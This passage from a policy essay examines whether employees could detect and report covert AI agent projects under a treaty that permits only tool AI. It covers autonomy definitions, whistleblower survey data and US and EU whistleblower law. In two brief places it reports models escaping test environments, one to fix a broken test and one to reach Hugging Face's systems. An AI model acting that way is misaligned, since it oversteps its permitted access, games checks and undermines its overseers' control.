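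The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a math problem many times, and a program compares each attempt with the known answer. For coding tasks, the check might be a set of tests that the model's code must pass. Training then adjusts the model to produce successful lines of reasoning more often.

Developers can also reward success on longer tasks. The model writes a command, such as a web search or an edit to a file, and another program runs it and returns the result as text. The reward may come only after dozens of commands, when the model has booked a flight or fixed a bug. This training teaches the model to recover from mistakes and keep track of a goal.

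Even then, the model only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, a program that gives the model a goal, then carries out its commands and returns the results until the model finishes or somebody stops it.

| Step | What the developer does | Would a lawful coding or research tool need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trains the model to predict text | Yes |
| RL on checkable tasks | Rewards correct answers and working code | Usually |
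| Training on tool use and long tasks | Rewards success after a series of commands | Often, at least for short series |
| Scaffold | Connects the model to tools in a loop | Often, if the loop is short or a person approves each step |

Training on very long tasks is the most suspicious of these steps, because a tool that answers one question at a time gains little from it. But a coding tool may have to read dozens of files before it can suggest a good fix, so training on long tasks isn't proof of agent training by itself.

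A tool can also become an agent without further training. Suppose a lawful coding assistant suggests repairs, which a programmer copies into a file. A new scaffold could copy in each repair automatically, run the tests, return the errors to the assistant and prompt it to try again, all night. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) argues more generally that new tools, memory or surroundings can greatly change how agent-like a system is, even if the underlying model stays the same. The engineers who trained the assistant might never hear about the new scaffold.

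### Could an engineer apply the existing definitions?

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an agent and noted that even leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and use of tools. An engineer could apply Anthropic's definition to a scaffold by checking whether the code fixes the order of the steps or lets the model choose the next one. Neither definition would help someone preparing training data, because both describe a finished system.

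The most concrete tests come from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of 30 agents on the market. To qualify, a system had to make at least three tool calls on its own, accept a broad goal without step-by-step instructions, choose its tools and have write access to a computer. An engineer could check most of this in a few minutes. But the criteria are far too broad for a ban. A research assistant that searches the web, opens a paper and saves a summary has already made three tool calls. The index was meant to document products, and it leaves out systems that companies use only internally. A covert agent would probably be one of those.

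Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect their surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They give a Waymo self-driving car a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality, and they give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older language model, a 3 for both when it can use tools. Separate scores suit a proposal like Aguirre's, which would allow the car because it is narrow. But the efficacy score could mislead an engineer on a training project. A simulation is a natural place to train an agent, and a system that can act only inside one scores lower than a system with the same abilities in the real world.

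*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines five levels by the user's role. The user is an operator who directs the work at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4, and an observer who can only watch or switch the system off at level 5. The paper illustrates all five levels with the same model, the same tools and the same request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 1 the model suggests search terms while the user does the research, and at level 5 it produces the whole report alone.

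Autonomy is therefore partly a design choice, so an observer can't infer it from a model's abilities. Feng and colleagues think inspecting the code gives only a preliminary idea of a system's autonomy, because it doesn't show how the user and the system interact. They propose running the system without help, then adding more help each round until it succeeds. An engineer would need a working system and several rounds of testing, which would be hard to arrange unnoticed. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels for agents that companies build for themselves, so the scale can at least cover the internal systems missing from the Index.

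The numbering of autonomy levels could also cause mistakes. Staufer and colleagues equate level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, "intermediate autonomy", with level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. An employee who had heard only that "level 3" was illegal would have to find out which scale the rule used.

### Do tools tend to become agents?

Holden Karnofsky, who helped popularize the idea of tool AI, described tools and agents as differing only in their last step. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool then shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. An engineer who works only on the calculation would do the same job in either case.

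In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes Karnofsky and argues that developers will keep adding the last step, for two reasons. The first is economic, because a person slows the system down. If a person takes up half the time of each trading decision, improving the program can at most double the speed, and going faster requires removing the person. The second is that as AI gets better, the person becomes less able to catch its mistakes.

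Branwen's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run or how long to think should learn more from the same resources. An agent can also behave like a tool by declining to act. Branwen concludes that the best agent will always do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

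This second argument shows that agents have an advantage, but not that the advantage would outweigh the penalties for breaking a ban. Branwen also uses "action" broadly enough to include a neural network's choice of which parts of its input to focus on. Almost every modern language model does that, so an employee could not use this sense to recognize a violation.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, reaches a different conclusion about the value of general agents. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. Some would build new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could. Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand over fast decisions to AI, such as when to launch a defensive missile. Strategic decisions are slower, and an AI system good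 enough to make them could instead offer people excellent options to choose from.

Drexler's case supports a tool-only rule less than it first appears to. His services include agents with limited tasks, and he acknowledges there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents. He also expects that people will build general agents unless someone prevents it. The market has since moved toward agents, as Branwen predicted. Of the 30 products in the Index, 24 first appeared or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

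On either account, a breach would be hard to notice. A team under commercial pressure might remove one approval step at a time, so that no single change seemed to turn the tool into an agent. In a company organized around services, each team might build something lawful, and only the people who connected the services would see what the combined system could do.

Employees might also see signs of agency in an honest project. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them act more like agents, whatever their engineers want. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. An employee who found something similar in the logs of a tool project would have good reason to worry, but the finding would not show that the company had set out to build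 an agent.

### What three workers could honestly report

Suppose a company asks an engineer to build a simulated web browser. The engineer creates imitation shops and airline sites, writes tasks, and adds code that rewards a model for completing them. The engineer could report what the tasks were, how many actions the model could take in each attempt, and whether the simulation ever paused for a person's approval.

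The engineer could not honestly report that the company was training an agent, because it might be teaching a research tool to read web pages or testing whether a lawful shopping assistant falls for scams. Practice at making purchases would make the first explanation less likely, since a research tool has little need for it. A request to run thousands of copies of the browser at once, month after month, would suggest training rather than testing.

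A contractor who grades records of long tasks sees what a model did. After a few weeks, the contractor could report how many actions a typical task took, how often a person stepped in and whether the model used information from earlier tasks. But the company may have chosen unusual records, and the contractor may not know whether it uses the grades to train a model or only to evaluate a finished product. Someone who works through an agency may not know which company the records come from.

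The records could also be misleading about human involvement. Feng and colleagues count another AI system as a possible "user". A record in which the user approves every purchase might therefore involve no human, and the contractor would have no way to tell.

A manager with access to the deployment plan has the most direct evidence. The plan would list the system's tools, the accounts it could use and the actions that needed approval. The manager could report, for example, that the company intended to let the system run for a week with its own passwords and no supervision. But the manager might not know whether the system could do this, or might mistake a salesperson's ambition for a technical fact. A project that wanted an agent only for its own research might never write such a plan.

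Together, the three accounts would be far stronger evidence than any one of them, because they would cover the training, the behavior and the intended use. But the workers might never meet, and a Verifier would first have to establish that all three were describing the same system.

### Why a vague rule produces silence and mistakes

Many whistleblower laws protect people who report in error if they reasonably believed that someone was breaking the law. A vague rule makes it hard to know which beliefs are reasonable. The engineer in the example might say nothing for fear of being wrong, while a colleague on a lawful project might report every simulated browser.

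In the earlier example of 10,000 countries, 200 of them with a hidden project, a single report was right 38 percent of the time. Suppose a vague rule cuts the share of hidden projects that produce a report from 30 to 15 percent, and raises the share of innocent countries that produce one from 1 to 5 percent. There would then be 30 true reports and 490 false ones, so a report would be right only about 6 percent of the time.

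*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from published lists of notable whistleblower cases. In at least 90 percent of the sampled cases, the whistleblower knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Of the three workers above, only the manager might know that much. The sample contains only successful reports, so it cannot show how many people with partial knowledge stayed silent or failed to convince anyone. But it suggests that a system for reporting covert agent work would have to get useful reports from people who know less than most famous whistleblowers did.

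### Clearer triggers for a report

A treaty could tell employees to report specific facts and leave the Verifier to decide whether those facts indicate an agent. The table compares five possible triggers for a report.

| Trigger | What it would miss | Lawful work it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| A task exceeds a set number of actions | A long task that a scaffold divides into short ones | A research tool that reads hundreds of papers |
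| A system acts without a person's approval | A person who approves everything without looking | A coding tool that runs tests overnight on an isolated computer |
| A system keeps memory between tasks | An agent that finishes within one session | A chatbot that remembers a user's preferences |
| An RL run is missing from the company's declarations | A declared run with a false description; an agent made by scaffold alone | A lawful run that somebody forgot to declare |
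| A system gains new tools or permissions that the company has not declared | A secret copy on computers outside the declared project | Routine software updates |

How well a limit on task length works depends heavily on the number chosen. The Index's figure of three tool calls would catch a great deal of lawful work, but a limit of several hundred would allow capable agents. Counting only actions that change something outside the system would exempt the tool that reads papers, but it would also exempt an agent still training in a simulation.

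Unsupervised action is closer to what a tool-only rule is meant to prevent, but a developer could technically comply by having someone routinely click "approve". Feng and colleagues warn that users who lose interest may approve actions carelessly. They add that an agent that needs only a simple approval to succeed may be about as risky as one that needs none.

Persistent memory matters because it lets a system pursue a goal over days or weeks. It is a weak trigger, though, since many harmless products have it too. An agent can also keep notes in an ordinary file, which an employee might not recognize as memory.

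Undeclared RL runs are easier to judge, because an employee would only have to compare the work with a list, without deciding whether the model was an agent. Scher suggests that organizations doing sensitive research should register their plans in advance. If forbidden work then took place, either the authorities had misclassified a plan or somebody had committed a flagrant violation by evading registration, so a guilty developer would have fewer excuses. The trigger works only if employees can see the declarations, and if these are specific enough for the people doing the work to notice a false one. A declaration like "RL for product improvement" would be too vague because it could describe almost any run.

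A rule requiring employees to report undeclared changes to tools or permissions would cover cases where a scaffold turns a tool into an agent. The idea comes from Feng and colleagues' proposal for "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The certificate would lapse if the developer changed any of these. An engineer told to give a model access to a payment system could then check whether the certificate allowed it. Because software changes constantly, the rule would need to exempt minor updates to avoid producing many trivial reports.

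The best rule would probably cover both kinds of undeclared change and limit unsupervised actions that affect the outside world. Employees could check for the changes against a document, and the limit would apply even if the document was false.

Employees would also have to know about the triggers. Scher recommends teaching researchers what the rules forbid and how to report a violation, which would be relatively cheap. Contractors should get the same training, since the people who grade records might not otherwise know that the number of unsupervised actions matters.

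### An advice service for uncertain employees

Some cases would remain unclear under any rule. Beri and Baker suggest that an AI whistleblower office could include a body to advise people on whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. They point out that it may be difficult to tell whether a system is high-risk before it is released. Their cases also suggest that the stress of discovering wrongdoing can impair people's judgment.

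The engineer with the simulated browser could ask an adviser whether the work is reportable. The adviser might answer that building the browser was lawful, but that using it for an undeclared RL run would not be. The service would need technical staff and access to the company's declarations to say whether such a run had taken place. If it advised the engineer to report and the suspicion proved wrong, a written copy of the advice would be good evidence that the engineer's belief was reasonable.

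Telling a caller that a matter is not reportable carries more risk, because the caller may be the only witness and may know only a small part of the story. The service could keep a confidential record of each question and contact the caller again if someone else described related work. But such records would help a government trying to identify informants, and some people would call only if the service kept none.

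The service could also publish its answers without identifying details. Employees at other companies could then compare their own work with the published examples. But developers could use the same examples to design projects that stay just short of a trigger, so the Verifier would have to revise the triggers periodically.

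## What predicts whether employees report wrongdoing?

An employee who recognizes a violation and knows where to report it may still say nothing. Researchers have studied this choice since the 1980s, mostly by asking government and company employees about fraud, waste and safety violations. Their results are an imperfect guide to how employees of a secret AI project would behave, but they show what witnesses tend to care about and how often they report.

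### Five steps from seeing to reporting

The management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli described whistleblowing as a series of judgments. To report wrongdoing, a person has to:

1. notice that something is happening;
2. judge that it is wrong;
3. feel responsible for reporting it;
4. expect that a report would lead to action;
5. decide that reporting is worth the personal cost.

A person can stop at any of these steps. For example, an engineer might notice that a coding tool has run for a week without supervision but not know that this breaks a rule. Another might know the rule but assume the safety team has already reported the breach. A third might expect the authorities to ignore a report, or might fear losing their job.

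The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) provides evidence on most of these steps. In 2010 the Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, asked about 42,000 of them what would affect their decision whether to report wrongdoing if they saw it the next day. The table sorts some of the answers by step.

| Step | Concern | Share who said it would affect their decision |
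|---|---|---|
| Judging that it is wrong | Not having enough proof | 74% |
| Judging that it is wrong | The matter might not be serious enough | 58% |
| Feeling responsible | Someone else might already have reported it | 34% |
| Expecting action | Nobody would do anything to stop it | 54% |
| Weighing the cost | Worse relations with co-workers | 41% |
| Weighing the cost | Suspension, demotion or dismissal | 37% |

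Employees worried most often about having enough proof, although the law that protects federal whistleblowers requires only a reasonable belief that wrongdoing occurred. Many apparently held themselves to a higher standard than the law does.

The Board concluded that employees cared more about whether a report would lead to action than about what might happen to them. The employees were answering a hypothetical question, and they may have underestimated how afraid they would be. However, people who had actually kept quiet gave similar reasons in an earlier survey. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, 69 percent of federal employees who knew of misconduct in 1983 had not reported it. The most common reason, given by 53 percent, was a belief that nothing would be done, while 37 percent cited fear of reprisal. Some may have found it easier to blame management than to admit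 fear.

### How many witnesses report what they see?

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI) regularly surveys misconduct in business. Its 2024 report, *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace*, covers 2,845 employees of American companies, and its 2023 *Global Business Ethics Survey* covers 75,495 employees in 42 countries. *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) surveyed 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia. Of these, 233 had suspected a serious economic crime at their own company and said whether they had reported it.

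| Survey | Witnesses who reported | Reporters who perceived retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| US federal employees, 1992 | 60% | 37% of those identified as the source |
| US federal employees, 2010 | 65% | 36% of those identified as the source |
| Oelrich: China, Germany and Russia, 2017 | About 42% | Not measured |
| ECI: 42 countries, 2022–23 | 72% (median country) | 46% (median country) |
| ECI: US companies, 2023 | 64% | 49% |

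The surveys are hard to compare because they cover different kinds of wrongdoing. ECI asks about more than 20 kinds, including bullying and breaches of internet policy, while Oelrich asked only about significant crimes such as fraud and corruption. The lower reporting rate in Oelrich's study may mean that serious offenses are harder to report, but the surveys also covered different countries. ECI found that reporting in the United States fell from 75 percent in 2017 to 64 percent in 2023. Many of the steepest declines were in the reporting of illegal conduct, such as falsifying financial reports.

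These percentages are also a poor guide to whether reports would have reached an outside authority. Of the federal employees who saw wrongdoing in 2010, 33 percent told their immediate supervisor and 36 percent told a co-worker. Only 5 percent went to their agency's inspector general, and 0.6 percent to the news media. On a covert AI project, the supervisor might well be one of the organizers. An employee who followed the usual pattern would then alert the violators without informing the Verifier.

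Even 0.6 percent is about 24 times Grimes's highest estimate of the yearly chance that any one person exposes a large secret. If 500 people knew about a covert AI project and went to the press at that rate, the chance that at least one would do so within two years would exceed 99 percent. But the federal figure is probably a poor guide to such a project, because the most common wrongdoing in the survey was waste caused by a badly managed program, and presumably few of the witnesses risked prison for talking about it.

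### Do people act as they say they would?

The 1958 poll on reporting secret weapons measured only what people said they would do, which can differ from what they actually do. In *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture*, Ethisphere, which assesses companies' ethics programs, finds that more than 85 percent of employees say they would report misconduct, but fewer than half of those who see it report it.

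In Oelrich's study, another 935 employees who had never suspected a serious crime at their company rated how likely they would be to report one. They averaged 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. The 233 who had faced a real case averaged 2.70, counting a report as 5 and silence as 1. The gap is substantial, but it is between two groups of people, not between the same people's intentions and later actions.

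*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), an often-cited meta-analysis of 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 participants, examined how strongly reporting was related to features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing. The relationships were stronger for intended reports than for actual ones, so a factor that seems to strongly predict reporting in a questionnaire may be much less useful for predicting who will report. The study did not count how many people fail to act on their intentions.

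Oelrich found the reverse for fear of retaliation. In the main analysis, each extra point of fear on a five-point scale lowered reporting by 0.32 points in real cases but only 0.08 in hypothetical ones. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because people in real cases could score only 1 or 5, which makes any effect look larger. When Oelrich compared the real cases with only the most definite hypothetical answers, the two effects were almost the same. Fear seems to discourage reporting, but it is less certain that people underestimate its effect.

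Neither study gives a reliable profile of the employees likely to report wrongdoing. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that women and longer-serving employees were more likely to report, but gender, age, rank and length of service made no clear difference in Oelrich's real cases. A Verifier would therefore have little evidence for concentrating on, say, senior engineers.

The workplace is a better predictor. Employees in Oelrich's study reported more often when their company had measures such as a compliance officer, a code of conduct and training, although these did not make them less afraid. ECI likewise found that employees were 172 percent more likely to report misconduct if their company's ethics program was at least moderately developed than if it was underdeveloped. Some of this difference may be because honest companies are more likely to set up such programs. The organizers of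 a covert project would control its compliance office, so employees would have little reason to trust that office.

### Retaliation and loyalty

Retaliation is common, but it is usually milder than dismissal. Among federal employees who had been identified as the source of a report, 44 percent said in 2010 that nothing had happened to them as a result. Of those who experienced reprisals or threats, 64 percent said that colleagues or managers had shunned them, and half had received a poor performance appraisal. The share of all federal employees who perceived retaliation against whistleblowers rose from 8.1 percent in 2010 to 14.3 percent in 2016, then fell to 6.5 percent in 2021, according to Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023).

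High rates of retaliation can accompany high rates of reporting. In ECI's American survey, employees who worked on the road, such as at clients' offices, had both the highest reporting rate (78 percent) and the highest rate of perceived retaliation (74 percent). Retaliation comes after a report, so a workplace where many people speak up has more people to punish. A low retaliation rate could equally mean that everyone is too frightened to report anything.

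Loyalty to the wrongdoer also affects willingness to report. The 2005 meta-analysis found, puzzlingly, that people were more willing to report someone close to them. Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis (2022), in *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing*, combined 22 experiments with 4,316 participants and explained this by separating two kinds of closeness. Friendship or a shared group identity reduced willingness to report by 0.46 standard deviations, a moderate effect, while being near the wrongdoer in rank increased it by 0.34. Employees were therefore most willing to report a colleague of equal rank who was not a friend. All the experiments measured intentions, so the effects may be weaker in practice.

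Both effects would work against the Verifier in the case of a covert AI project. A small, vetted team is likely to contain friends, and the orders to break the rule would probably come from superiors. This is another reason to expect reports from people who work near a project rather than on it.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker's sample of notable whistleblowers also shows why people spoke up and what happened to them. Its 30 cases come from lists by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organization that supports whistleblowers. They date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker recorded up to 58 details about each person, the wrongdoing and what followed, using interviews, news reports and academic work.

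Their main results are below. In each range, the lower figure counts only the clear cases, and the upper figure also includes every case with missing evidence.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive, alone or with others | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Had to overcome fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Had to overcome doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |
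| Had to overcome social pressure | 47–77% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Made their first report to someone outside the organization | 50% |
| Made their last report to someone outside | At least 83% |

The figure for moral motives may be inflated, because whistleblowers have good reason to describe themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives even though the law entitled them to a share of any money the government recovered. But the sample leaves out colleagues who may have disapproved just as strongly and stayed silent, so a motive common among whistleblowers does not explain why they spoke.

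For the same reason, the table probably understates the deterrents. Between 20 and 30 percent of those who did speak lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four of the 30 received death threats, three of them employees of private companies. *What Happens After Whistleblowing* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025), a wider review, also reports that the literature often links the period after a disclosure to significant harm.

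The sample is also biased toward famous cases, and 73 percent of the cases took place in the United States. Anonymous reporters seldom become famous, so lists of notable whistleblowers mostly leave them out. Only 13 percent of the whistleblowers in the sample sought anonymity, whereas 80 percent of federal employees told the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board that being able to report without revealing their identity would be important to them.

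Between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. This is encouraging for a Verifier, because nearly everyone who fully understands a secret agent project may be working on it. However, moving from internal to external reports takes time. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, but half of those first reports stayed within the organization. In the 19 cases of ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. A team that needed only two years to build a banned agent could finish before the authorities stopped it.

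### Are AI researchers different?

AI researchers may have unusually large amounts of money to lose. Technology companies often pay partly in shares that employees come to own gradually over several years. Someone who leaves or loses their job usually gives up the shares they don't yet own. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman runs a rival company and was describing offers to a few people, so his claim shows little about ordinary engineers. Wealth could also make reporting easier, because someone who has already sold valuable shares can afford to be out of work.

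The field is also small. Beri and Baker quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, comparing San Francisco to a college town for AI researchers, who work together during the week and see one another at weekends. Someone who reports wrongdoing there could lose friends as well as job prospects. But gossip also travels quickly in such a place, which could give more people reason to suspect a hidden project. Batolas and colleagues' results suggest that those people might hesitate to report their friends.

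Some researchers may also believe that a rival will build a powerful agent if their company or country doesn't. Like employees who expect nobody to act on a report, they may see reporting as pointless, but they would think so even if the report led to successful action. Under a treaty, this belief would depend largely on whether the other side appeared to be complying. An engineer who trusted the other country's inspections could think that a report would help to prevent a race, while one who thought the other country was cheating might see the same report as helping an enemy.

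Strong views about the dangers of AI should make reporting more likely. In the 2010 federal survey, 97 percent of employees said a danger to people's lives would be important in deciding whether to report. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes similar concerns among AI staff, based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new models. Researchers and other employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

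Mills's sources were all willing to talk to a reporter, so their accounts cannot show what share of the staff agrees with them. The accounts do show that some employees of AI companies will discuss sensitive internal matters with an outsider, at least when the outsider withholds their names. Employees' concerns could become more important to a Verifier if the companies stop releasing their strongest models, because customers and independent testers could not examine those models and employees would be the main witnesses to what they could do. Mills reports that staff are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use.

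However, voicing concern is different from reporting a violation. *The Sound of Silence*, by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, describes Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing as perhaps the most frequently used. That definition covers immoral practices as well as illegal ones, so an employee who discloses that a company is training a dangerous model could count as a whistleblower even if the training is lawful. A treaty authority would need something more specific, such as evidence that a team had trained an agent outside its declared projects. The employee would have to accuse particular people of breaking a rule and might have to supply dates, records or code. That is riskier than expressing a general fear, and it requires more of the proof that federal employees worried about.

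Concern about AI is also unusually acceptable at these companies because their leaders share it. Altman has praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and the head of alignment at Anthropic has written that development is quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. An employee risks little by agreeing with them in public, but reporting a secret project would mean challenging the people who had approved it.

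Worry does not necessarily make people quit, either. The employees Mills describes were still working for companies whose models they feared. Some may believe they can do more good by staying, and without a ban they have no violation to report. A tool-only treaty would give them a definite rule and an authority that might enforce it. It would also give organizers of a covert project a reason to avoid hiring them.

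## Does the law protect AI staff who report?

An employer can fire or sue an employee who reports a secret project, or withhold their shares. Whistleblower laws exist to deter this, but many of them protect only people who report a breach of law, and no law forbids building an autonomous agent. To be protected, an employee who discovered and reported a secret agent project today would therefore usually have to show that the company had broken some other rule, or that the project could cause serious harm.

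Suppose an engineer in San Francisco learns that a small team at the company has trained an agent to work for weeks without supervision. The company has told nobody outside about it, and the agent has harmed no one. The engineer's protection would depend on which of these laws applied:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | A breach of a statute, rule or regulation | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
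| California's SB 53 | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | A danger from a defined catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a similar colleague with power to investigate |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or an American public body |
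| EU Whistleblower Directive, with Article 87 of the AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors, suppliers' staff and others | A breach of the AI Act | The company, a national authority or the EU's AI Office; sometimes the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill in the US Congress) | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or a security weakness | A superior, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress |

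### California

California law matters most for AI whistleblowers because most of the leading American developers have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code applies to every industry. According to FindLaw's text of the section, employees need only "reasonable cause to believe" that their information reveals a violation of the law, so they are still protected if they make a reasonable mistake. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity and employees whose relatives have reported.

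The engineer would have to identify a law that the company had broken. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, makes this easier. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of those internal risks. If the secret agent project violated the published plan, any employee could report the violation under section 1102.5.

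But SB 53 does not require a company to disclose every project. A developer could train the agent in secret and still follow its plan. The engineer would also need to know what the company had told the state, and a member of a small technical team might not know that.

SB 53 also protects reports of danger when the company has broken no law, but only for a "covered employee", someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Earlier drafts were broader, and San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the final wording for leaving out many job roles. It is uncertain how many roles are left out because, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by the legal research institute LawAI, a court could read the definition to include anyone with some responsibility for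 information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks.

Read narrowly, the law gives the most protection to a company's safety team, who are the people least likely to see a covert project because its organizers would have little reason to include them. An engineer who worked on the project, for example by building a simulated browser for the agent, would probably not be a covered employee.

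Even a covered employee would have to connect the agent to a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
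- carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The third item is closest to what worries supporters of a tool-only rule, but it would not cover an agent that reliably obeyed its developer, even though building that agent would break the rule. LawAI also worries that people will stay silent because nobody can calculate such a risk precisely.

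An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Under SB 53, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, which matters to someone who has just lost their income. The fine is a much weaker deterrent. LawAI points out that it is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 percent of the revenue at which SB 53 classes a developer as large.

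From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees, without identifying details. These summaries should show how often AI staff report, though a low number could equally mean that staff are afraid to report or that there is little misconduct.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had its own whistleblower section, covering employees, contractors and subcontractors, but the version that takes effect on January 1, 2027 has no such section. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the removal to amendments signed in March 2026, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates it to an earlier amendment. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, leaves employees' rights under other laws intact.

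Section 740 of New York's Labor Law is the most useful of those laws. It lets employees report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger doesn't have to involve a minimum number of deaths or a breach of law, so an engineer working in New York would have a better basis for a report here than in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The engineer would still have to explain what the agent might do and to whom, because a general fear of autonomous AI is unlikely to count as specific.

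Section 740 normally requires employees to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, and to give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. On a covert project, that could mean warning the organizers. But the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* lists exceptions that fit this situation well. Employees may report without telling a supervisor first if they reasonably believe that the supervisor would conceal the activity or destroy evidence, or already knows about it and will not correct it.

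The remedies include reinstatement, lost pay and, for willful retaliation, punitive damages. Threatening to report an employee to immigration authorities also counts as retaliation, which matters because the AI field employs many foreign researchers.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects more kinds of people than either state's law. It covers current, former and prospective workers, the self-employed, shareholders, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation for someone else's report. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and the employer has to prove that any punishment had another cause. Whistleblowers may go straight to an authority. In some cases they may go public, for instance if the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger.

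Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied this protection to reports of breaches of the Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It lets people report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through the same secure system.

An engineer in Paris who discovered the secret AI agent would still have to connect it to the AI Act, which does not prohibit autonomous agents. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a system goes on the market or into use, so a company still training its agent might have broken no rule. An engineer in San Francisco could report through the same tool, but would probably struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer there.

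### What Congress is considering

Congress has passed separate laws to protect whistleblowers in particular industries, but no federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. For example, a railroad worker who reports a hazardous condition has federal protection, but an AI engineer who reports a dangerous model may not.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a matching House bill (H.R. 3460). The Act would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates why this protection matters with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test and reached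 the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned the government.

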